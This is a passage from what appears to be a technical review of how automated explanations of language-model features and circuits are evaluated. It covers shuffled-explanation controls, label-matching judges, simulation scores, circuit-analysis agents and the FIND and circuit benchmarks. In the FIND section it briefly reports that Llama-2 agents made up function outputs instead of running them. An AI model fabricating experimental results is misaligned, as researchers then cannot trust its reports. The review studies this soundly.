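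Fuzzing scores for the random networks were often similar to those for the trained ones. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the results overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, where the random networks scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained network with random noise, so that a word had no consistent representation. The features from this control scored close to chance, so fuzzing could give low scores to features unrelated to the text.

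The likely explanation is that a random network still represents the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on individual words. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. If all of it falls on one token, H is 0. If it is spread equally over eight tokens, H is 3. Entropy was lower for the random networks than for the trained one, which means that their features were more often tied to a single token. In the trained network it rose in later layers, as it should if those features represent more abstract concepts.

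An explanation such as "the word 'river'" can be entirely correct for a feature in a random network and so deserve its high score, but that score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Paulo and colleagues tested a different control, in which they kept the trained language model but left the SAE untrained. Median scores fell to 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. Detection and fuzzing scores can therefore reveal a meaningless SAE on a trained network, but they can be high even when the network itself has learned nothing.

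### Controls for detection, fuzzing and simulation

The easiest control is to score shuffled explanations on the same items. If they score nearly as well as the real ones, the score is weak evidence of the explanations' quality. Every average should be reported with this control, including average detection scores, where it can give a clear result. On 50 of Neuronpedia's features, Jev's detection accuracy was 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

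Chen also recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule on the same items. The rules should at least cover the position and number of marks in fuzzing, and the position of tokens and the order of passages in simulation. Researchers should choose them in advance, because a rule picked afterwards from many candidates will look better than it is. For any rule that reads only the marks, there is a limit on how well it can do:

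balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns on activating and non-activating examples. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. The software could bring TV to 0 by giving each non-activating example the marks of a randomly chosen activating example of the same length. A rule based on marks would then average 0.5. Chen derived this fix but has not built a test set with it.

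The explainer and the scorer also need separate examples. In the version of delphi that Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been used to write its explanation. An explanation that merely listed those examples would score higher because of this overlap. Some of the non-activating examples should be near misses, such as passages containing the same word in another context. If the claim is that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, the same pipeline should also be run on a randomized copy of the model.

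Finally, the scores have to be repeatable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends scoring the features on several random draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. In its own experiments, no score reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model.

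## Trained explainers scored against labels and by simulation

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores don't show how a similarity metric would have ranked the same descriptions. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 neurons, but their descriptions came from similar prompts and earned similar scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* allows a clearer comparison because it tested nine explainers (methods of writing descriptions), from an untrained model to models fine-tuned on many labeled features. It scored each description of an SAE feature on its resemblance to an existing label and, separately, on how well it predicted the feature's activations.

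### One description, two scores

The features come from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with about 131,000 features per layer, and their labels come from Neuronpedia. An explainer receives a prompt asking what a word means, with a feature's direction in place of the word. Fine-tuning trains it to answer with that feature's label. The held-out test set contains 50 features from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in all.

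Two of the nine explainers involve no fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbor method finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new direction and copies its label. SelfIE inserts the direction into a prompt for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and asks the model for a definition. Its answers depend heavily on the length of the inserted vector, so the team tried five lengths and reported the best result, which is an upper bound on what SelfIE can do.

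For the similarity score, GPT-4.1-mini rates from 1 to 5 how well the new description matches the Neuronpedia label, and the team converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt asks whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates, but the model receives only the two texts. Without passages or activations, it has no way to check whether the label is right. The examples in the prompt also count some descriptions as close matches even though they lead to different predictions. "Mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 against "references to music", but a reader of the first would expect the feature not to activate on most passages about music.

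The team checked the judge against a person, who chose the better description in each of 100 pairs of test cases. The two agreed exactly on 64 pairs and made opposite choices on 3. Agreement was 81% with partial credit for near agreement. This shows that the judge compares texts much as a person does, but not that the labels are correct.

For the behavior-predicting score, the team trained a simulator by the method that Choi and colleagues had developed for neurons. According to the model card from Transluce, the research lab that released it, the simulator is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score is

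simulation score = average over passages x of corrₜ(a(x, t), â(x, t, E))

where E is the explanation, a(x, t) is the real activation on token t, and â(x, t, E) is the predicted one. This formula computes a correlation within each passage before averaging. A simulator therefore gets no credit for knowing only which passages are active, which was enough to outscore GPT-4 on OpenAI's data. The score also doesn't test whether an explanation can distinguish active passages from inactive ones.

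The table gives both scores out of 100, with standard errors. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small number of added weights. The 70B model uses longer vectors than the 8B model, so it needs a projection to convert them. In one version the team first trained the projection to match the two models' activations, and in the other the projection started from random values.

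| Explainer | Judge's similarity to the label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 ± 0.8 | 42.7 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 ± 0.9 | 44.6 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 ± 0.9 | 45.1 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pretrained projection | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 45.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 ± 0.9 | 40.6 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 ± 1.0 | 39.5 ± 0.8 |
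| Nearest neighbor | 58.5 ± 1.0 | 33.7 ± 0.8 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 ± 1.0 | 36.4 ± 0.8 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 ± 0.8 |

### Where the judge and the simulator disagree

The labels score 100 with the judge because each one matches itself. They score 43.3 by simulation, and four of the explainers trained on them score higher, up to 45.6. The judge's scores can't reflect this improvement, because any departure from the label counts as an error.

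Of the two untrained methods, nearest neighbor beats SelfIE by 18 points with the judge but loses to it by almost 3 points in simulation. SelfIE had five attempts at each feature, which may account for its lead in simulation, but it had the same advantage with the judge and still lost. A likely reason for that loss is that the labels nearest neighbor copies always have Neuronpedia's phrasing and typical subject matter, whether or not they fit the new feature, while SelfIE answers as if it were defining a word. The team also tested both methods on whole activation vectors, which have no labels, so only the simulator could score them. SelfIE was ahead there too, by 43.3 to 38.9.

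The paper doesn't report a rank correlation between the two scores, but its table contains enough information to calculate one here. With n explainers and a difference d between each explainer's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Across all nine explainers, Spearman's ρ between the two scores is about 0.67 (Σd² = 40). Across the five that the judge ranked highest, ρ is −0.9 (Σd² = 38), so the two scores put those five in nearly opposite orders.

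The negative correlation should be read with caution, because the judge's top four explainers scored within 1.1 points of one another, which is within the margin of error. About 8% of random orderings of five items would also give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. Two disagreements between the judge and simulation are better supported. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was level with the best explainers according to the judge but significantly below the best in simulation. The 70B model with the pretrained projection was level with the best in simulation, although the judge scored it significantly lower than the best. The judge can therefore separate strong explainers from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to which strong explainer is best, much as ROUGE was for summarizers with nearly equal scores.

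The team also repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, but reported only the judge's scores. The instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and the base version 43.5, which the paper attributes to abilities gained from instruction tuning. The gap is too large to dismiss as noise. But on Llama, the instruction-tuned explainer did slightly better than the base model with the judge and worse in simulation, so without a simulation score, the Gemma result doesn't show that the instruction-tuned version explains better.

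### Descriptions that the judge scored zero

To find out why the scores differ, the team examined 100 descriptions from a trained explainer that the judge had given a zero. They sorted them by the source of the problem:

| Source of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Label that was wrong, vague or only partly right | 43.5% |
| Real error by the explainer | 27% |
| Feature that fires too rarely to describe reliably | 18% |
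| Mistake by the judge in comparing the texts | 11% |

In one case, a feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", which is correct but scored zero. A more accurate comparison of the texts would have fixed the score in only 11% of the cases.

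The audit doesn't show how often Neuronpedia's labels are wrong overall. Bad labels are most likely to turn up among descriptions that scored zero, so the rate among all features is probably much lower. The audit also didn't cover the opposite error, in which an explainer repeats a bad label and gets a high score. Estimating how often this happens would require a similar check of high-scoring descriptions.

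Neuronpedia's labels are themselves generated by an automated pipeline. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled one Llama Scope feature "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", using a version of OpenAI's method at the request of a bot. The feature's Neuronpedia page lists no scores for that label. The paper calls such labels "gold", which gives them more authority than this process can support.

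### A simulator trained on the same labels

The simulator's training also used Neuronpedia labels, which is a weakness. Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator trained by their method can learn to link descriptions to activations through patterns that make no sense to a person, and may then give higher scores to descriptions that are harder to understand.

They tested for this by rescoring their automatic and human-written neuron descriptions with a simulator that had no such training, the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted the way OpenAI had. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for automatic descriptions and from 0.55 to 0.34 for human ones. The automatic description scored higher on 65 of 100 neurons, compared with 75 under the trained simulator. Changing the simulator thus greatly lowered the scores but had little effect on the comparison between automatic and human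 descriptions. The human annotator had been allowed to revise descriptions to raise their scores under the trained simulator, which made the test demanding in one respect.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports no such check for its own simulator. If that simulator has learned Neuronpedia's conventions, it should favor descriptions written in Neuronpedia's style. This would help the nearest-neighbor method, which copies the labels word for word, so that method's loss to SelfIE is more convincing. The bias is a bigger problem when comparing the trained explainers with the labels. A trained explainer tends to write a typical label, and a simulator trained on labels may be best at using typical ones. Similarly, MILAN's typical phrases matched annotators better than the annotators matched one another. The 2.3-point lead over the labels is small enough that this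 bias could explain it.

EleutherAI noted that simulation is lenient toward broad descriptions, which may matter here too. The explainer's phrase about comparisons and contrasts is broader than "rather than" and "not", and a passage-by-passage correlation might not penalize the difference.

### Other behavioral tests of the labels

Better evidence that explainers can improve on their training labels comes from Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts a feature's direction h into a vector that the model can describe:

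f(h) = α·h + b

The number α sets the length of the vector, and b is a fixed vector added to every input. For an 8B model, this gives 4,097 trainable numbers. Some adapters also have a low-rank term, which lets them treat some directions differently from others.

They scored the descriptions by generation and by detection. In generation scoring, a language model writes short conversations that fit a description, and the hit rate is the share of conversations that activate the feature at all. The detection score was reported as F1. Neither score used a simulator trained on labels. Each method supplied six candidate descriptions per feature. The team chose the best candidate in one round of testing and scored it again in a fresh round, so that a lucky first result would not inflate its final score.

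The table covers features the adapters did not see in training. The Llama Scope labels come from the same Neuronpedia collection as before, and the other set comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

| Source of the descriptions | Hit rate, Llama Scope (8B) | Detection F1, Llama Scope (8B) | Hit rate, Goodfire (70B) | Detection F1, Goodfire (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 36.6% | 0.722 | 50.0% | 0.673 |
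| Original labels and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Adapter | 46.1% | 0.706 | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Adapter with low-rank term | 44.6% | 0.722 | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Untrained SelfIE | 30.1% | 0.577 | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The fairest comparison is with the paraphrased labels, because those candidates also differ from one another. The adapters score higher than them on both tests for the 70B model. On Llama Scope, the adapters have higher hit rates but only tie with the original labels on detection. On a third set, for Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter and the paraphrased labels have almost the same hit rate (38.9% and 39.1%). Explainers can therefore score higher than their labels, but not on every model or test.

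Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements, where the line can be closer to the truth than the individual points. A label may be wrong because a language model misread a few passages. If such mistakes are mostly unrelated to the feature's direction, an adapter trained on thousands of labels can't learn them and will learn the general pattern instead. Mistakes that the labeling pipeline makes consistently would not average out.

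One Goodfire feature shares the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 other features. Only 2% of conversations written from this label activated the feature, compared with 100% of those written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, but among 3,243 Llama Scope test features they found 87 for which the label and its paraphrases never activated the feature in ten tries, while one of the adapter's descriptions did so every time.

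Generation scoring also depends on wording. Choosing among paraphrases raised the hit rate by 4.5 points on Llama Scope and 10.4 on the 70B model, although a paraphrase adds no information about the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* had found simulation and detection less sensitive to paraphrase.

### How much of label matching is convention

The adapters offer a way to measure how much a model gains by learning how labels are usually written. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words of the correct label. On Llama Scope, the loss was 4.83 with no adapter, 4.54 with only the scale α, 1.79 once the fixed vector b was added, and 1.62 with the best low-rank term. The fixed vector therefore accounts for about 85% of the total reduction in loss.

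This vector is the same for every feature, so it can't contain information about any particular one. When Pepper and colleagues gave the adapter an empty input, the model wrote generic descriptions like those in the training labels. An adapter trained on labels in capital letters produced accurate descriptions in capital letters. Most of the improvement in matching reference text can therefore come from something unrelated to the feature being described. Some of that improvement is useful, since the fixed vector also seems to put the model in a state where it can interpret the feature's direction. Cross-entropy is also much more sensitive to wording than a language-model judge, which ought to ignore capitals and stock openings.

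A closer match to the labels did not reliably mean a better description. For the Gemma features, the adapter with the low-rank term had the lowest loss (1.88) and the lowest hit rate (32.8%), while the simple adapter had the highest loss (2.01) and the highest hit rate (38.9%). An adapter that could transform every direction freely was between them on both measures. On Llama Scope, the low-rank term also improved the match to the labels and slightly lowered the hit rate, but it raised the detection score. Pepper and colleagues also found that, within a single adapter, the input scale that best reproduced the labels often did not give the best hit rate.

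These results support the convention charge more directly than the fluency charge. SelfIE's descriptions are usually fluent even when they are wrong. For the event-listener feature, it produced a description of "a small hill or mound of earth" at one scale and of a formal meeting at another. Fluent wording alone evidently does not earn a high score from the language-model judge, which scored SelfIE lowest of the nine explainers.

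### The same evidence in fluent prose

Testing fluency properly requires changing the wording while keeping the evidence the same. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests fluency this way on explanations of a model's answers rather than of its units. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and an attribution method identified the sentences and words that most affected each answer. Hong and Roth put this evidence into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite it as one fluent sentence and instructed it to add nothing.

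GPT-5-mini then predicted how the same model would answer another question about the same passage, once with the explanation and once without. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 question pairs. The ranges cover the three models.

| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
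| Sentence and word, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting of the selected evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent version barely helped, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor its gain for the one model tested was only 0.6 points. This doesn't prove that fluency does harm, because the rewriter had to produce a single concise sentence and may have dropped details that the template quoted in full. The result does show that good prose adds little to a prediction-based score. If reference-matching metrics reward fluency, they reward something of little use for prediction, but Hong and Roth did not test whether they do.

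Their study also suggests that prediction scores can overstate how much an explanation reveals about a particular model. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit would therefore be available from a different model's reasoning. Much of what the predictor learned was probably how to answer questions about the passage, not anything specific to Llama.

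### Plausible explanations and wrong predictions

Human approval is another possible standard for an explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether the explanations people find plausible are also the ones that let them predict a model's answers. Their measure, counterfactual simulatability, uses new questions related to the one the model has explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The measure's precision is

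precision = new questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer / new questions on which the explanation implies an answer

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it leads to a wrong prediction about the model.

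The team collected explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote up to ten new questions for each explanation, and people predicted the answers. Average precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the team made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, so the measure can be used to identify bad explanations.

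Other people rated how plausible the explanations were, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. Across the four explanations of each question, precision and plausibility had a Pearson correlation of 0.012 and a Spearman correlation of 0.021. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters can't be the main reason these correlations are so close to zero. Noise in the precision scores may also contribute, because each score is based on only a few questions.

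Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models more predictable. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 results, where human ratings and simulation scores mostly agreed on which prompt was best. One difference is that Lee and colleagues had their raters look at each neuron's activations before judging its description. A plausibility rating depends on whether the explanation is true and coherent, which a reader can judge without knowing how the model behaves on other questions.

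## Circuit-analysis agents compared with published findings

Published accounts of circuits seem to be better references than the machine-written labels that explainers learn from, because researchers based them on careful experiments. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an automated system that agrees with these accounts has understood the circuits.

### An agent that studies attention heads

Wang and colleagues traced the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect-object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the remaining name.

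Attention heads perform most of this computation. A head's query-key (QK) weights determine how strongly it attends to each earlier token, and its output-value (OV) weights determine what it copies from those tokens. In this circuit, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make later heads attend less to that name. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

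The agent built by Haklay's team runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 example prompts and one component of a known circuit, either an attention head or an MLP layer. Its tools show where a head attends, which words a component's output promotes, and how the model's answer changes when an activation from another prompt replaces the component's own. In each round, the agent proposes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. For example, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head responds only to giving. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by function and describes each group.

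For comparison, a one-pass system gives Claude a fixed set of experimental results and immediately asks for an explanation. The team ran both systems on six circuits from earlier papers. Two perform the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others compare years, complete acronyms, recall an object's color, and track which object is in which box.

### Three measures of agreement

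For the first measure, GPT-5 reads the system's explanation of a component and picks the closest match among the published descriptions of the circuit's component groups. The score is the share of components matched to the right group.

For the second measure, GPT-5 does the same with the system's description of each group:

accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ (correctly matched components in group j / all components in group j)

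where m is the number of groups the system formed. If a group contains three name movers and one S-inhibition head, and GPT-5 matches its description to the name movers, that group scores 0.75.

The third measure, which doesn't use a judge, pairs the system's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible fall in paired groups. The score is the share of components that do.

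Both systems scored fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly. The agent did about as well as the one-pass system, so being able to design experiments did not consistently help it.

These measures are coarse, because an explanation only has to be closer to the right description than to a few others. The published circuit for comparing years has two groups, one containing only attention heads and the other only MLP layers. Sorting the components by type would therefore get a perfect score on the third measure without any experiments. The systems also group components separately for each position in the prompt. Based on the published roles, position alone would place 10 of the 18 heads in the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit correctly. As with fuzzing, a high score means little until someone compares it with the scores from rules like these.

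### Published accounts that are wrong or partial

The experts may be wrong in some of the cases where the agent disagrees with them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M (layer 2, head 6) a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay's team then checked 150 texts from a general collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

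The label may still be reasonable for the indirect-object prompts it was meant to describe. It may also reflect a lenient threshold. The 2024 paper, which followed heads through training, counted a head as having a role if it scored above 10% on a test for that role and removing it hurt the model's performance. The paper also found that roles change during training. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, so a label that is right for one version of a model can be wrong for a later one.

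The published description of the box-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B has a similar problem on a larger scale. It labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Across 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time. One head's output favored a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The heads might still retrieve the right object collectively, but the description fits many of them poorly as individual heads.

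A label can also be accurate but too narrow. Wang's team found that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. They called it a negative name mover and speculated that it prevents the model from becoming overconfident. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general rule. When earlier layers are about to repeat a word from the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". A version of the head that did only this preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. If the older label is the reference, an agent that discovers the general rule gets no more credit than one that repeats "negative name mover".

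### Recall and guesswork

Claude's training data may also have included the papers it was supposed to replicate. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without web access or any experiments. The answer printed in the paper puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right group, with two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, though less accurately.

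This kind of recall is easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. Its imperfect scores also made it look as if it was working from evidence. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings, yet it guessed a broadly similar procedure from one example prompt. It could guess most of the steps from the task itself, since any solution has to link objects to boxes, find the right box and retrieve its contents.

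To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the GPT-2 indirect-object task:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × randomly shuffled result

Claude receives the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had only been recalling the paper, shuffled results would have made little difference, so memory alone does not explain its performance.

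The steady accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the correct name and 0.02 on each of ten other tokens. At α = 0.7, the correct name still gets about 0.25 in every prompt, while a larger false peak of about 0.57 falls on a random token. A careful analyst could find the real pattern by comparing several prompts. But a model that remembered the possible roles would need much less evidence to choose among them, and the experiment can't rule out that the model combined memory with evidence in this way.

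### Scoring the research as well as the conclusion

All three measures evaluate only the final answer. They don't measure the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses, which the team sees as an advantage over the one-pass system.

The agent's report on head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, shows how reference matching can miss differences between explanations. The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and fails for non-human entities such as companies. In the published account, the head copies names it attends to, with no such restriction. The two descriptions lead to different expectations for the agent's test prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". A judge would probably accept either, since both are clearly closest to the name-mover description. A behavior-predicting test on prompts like this one could show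 which description better predicts what the head does.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to evaluate the research itself. The agent checks whether the code and results support a report's claims, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings hold in new settings. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it.

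More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. One replication of the acronym circuit reported a correlation of 0.66, but rerunning the analysis gave 0.72 because the original run had used only some of the examples. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge, so the agreement figures are somewhat uncertain. Unlike matching against a published answer, the evaluation can expose a conclusion that the experiments don't support.

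### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay's team also proposed a measure that needs no published account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Swap the QK weights of two heads, run the model on 40 task examples and measure how far its next-token probabilities move.
2. Restore the model and do the same with the OV weights.
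3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat for every pair, then check whether heads in the same group are closer to one another than to heads in other groups.

The distance is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's original and changed predictions, the same quantity that OpenAI used in ablation scoring.

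The last step uses the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads in a circuit. The last column compares how the silhouette score and the third measure of agreement rank the systems' groupings.

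| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-pass, mean | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
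| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups scored well above random ones in all five circuits, which is good evidence that the measure detects real similarities between heads. The table omits the circuit for comparing years because all its attention heads belong to one group, so there is no second group to compare them with. The correlations with expert agreement are positive but uneven. The near-zero result for Pythia-160M could mean that either the experts' grouping or the swap measure is poor. Four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain a single head, which leaves little to test.

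Swapping also has weaknesses. Two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable even if they do different things. Heads in different layers may also perform the same function on differently encoded inputs, so swapping their weights could break both.

The silhouette score's main limitation is that it evaluates groupings and not the wording of explanations. If someone relabeled all the name movers "previous-token heads", the score would stay the same. The box-tracking circuit may be a real example, since the experts' grouping scored 0.17 even though "value fetcher" fits many of the heads badly. Checking the wording requires testing what it predicts, using measures such as the intervention scores for single features.

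### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can avoid doubtful references by building the thing to be explained. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 such functions. Some operate on numbers or strings of letters. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, such as road transport, or a component that recalls facts, such as the capital of a country. Some have a planted exception, for example returning "undefined" for countries in South America. The system being tested can run a function on any input but can't see its code.

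FIND mostly scores a description by how well it predicts the function's behavior. If a system describes a function as selective for Greek mythology, an evaluator model uses that description to pick which of "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" the function should respond to. Each function gets ten such questions, and guessing would get a third of them right. For numerical functions, the system writes code, and FIND compares the code's output with the function's.

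The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents using Llama-2 often made up a function's outputs instead of running it, and they scored at chance level (0.34) on the concept functions. An agent that made up results for a famous circuit might still have reached the published answer.

On FIND, experimenting also helped GPT-4 on factual functions. It scored 0.74 when it saw only a fixed set of examples and 0.92 when it could also run its own tests. On concept functions, it scored 0.89 either way.

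The same paper shows that a similarity judge can be unreliable even when the reference is correct. When GPT-4 compared descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same function, although they give different predictions for "boat". It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the version with an exception for South America.

FIND's prediction test is more sensitive but still lenient. Only two of the ten questions cover a planted exception, so missing it lowers a description's score by at most 0.2. GPT-4 missed nearly all the exceptions, yet its descriptions of functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of ordinary functions. For string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but its code reproduced the function in only 23% of cases.

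Even a planted reference may be inexact. The language model Vicuna-13B carries out the concept and fact functions, and it answered only 91.2% of the factual tests correctly. The "hiking" function averaged only 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, for words that people associate with hiking.

### Circuits with known roles

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Unlike FIND's functions, these transformers have inner parts to explain, and their circuits follow known programs. One transformer outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Khan's team left out the indirect-object task because agents might have memorized it.

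The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. It then assigns one of five role tags, writes a description and summarizes what the whole circuit does. Two language models score each description against the reference, and the lower score counts. These scores agreed well with human ratings.

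The table's last row is a simple rule calculated from the benchmark's tag counts. It tags every MLP layer as a "mapper" and every attention head as an "aggregator", the most common tag for each component type.

| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
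| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |
| Rule based on component type | 64% | – | – |

The rule comes within three points of Qwen, though it has the advantage of using information about which tags are common. The tags are therefore weak evidence of understanding, and the descriptions separate the models much better.

A correct reference avoids the problem of copied errors, and an agent can't recall an unpublished circuit from a paper. A correct reference can also reveal mistakes about how a component works. In the "x" circuit, one description was right that the attention head computes a running fraction but wrong that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens, so the description received only partial credit. A test of only the head's output might have missed the error.

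A correct answer does not show that an agent analyzed the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did (77%) but did worse on the individual components. It ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Removing the testing stage from HyVE lowered its description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07.

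Success on built circuits may not carry over to ordinary models either, though the evidence here comes from a single small circuit. Khan's team also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had matched Claude on the built circuits. Gemini often described signals that only accompany the right answer as causes of it.

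The reference roles for the Llama circuit came from the researchers' own experiments, because nobody designed the circuit. Such a reference could be wrong. For example, removing one attention head did not affect accuracy unless the researchers also removed two other heads that do the same job. If they had removed only that head, the reference would have listed it as irrelevant, and an agent that found its real role would have lost points.

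## Descriptions of single activations, scored by reconstruction

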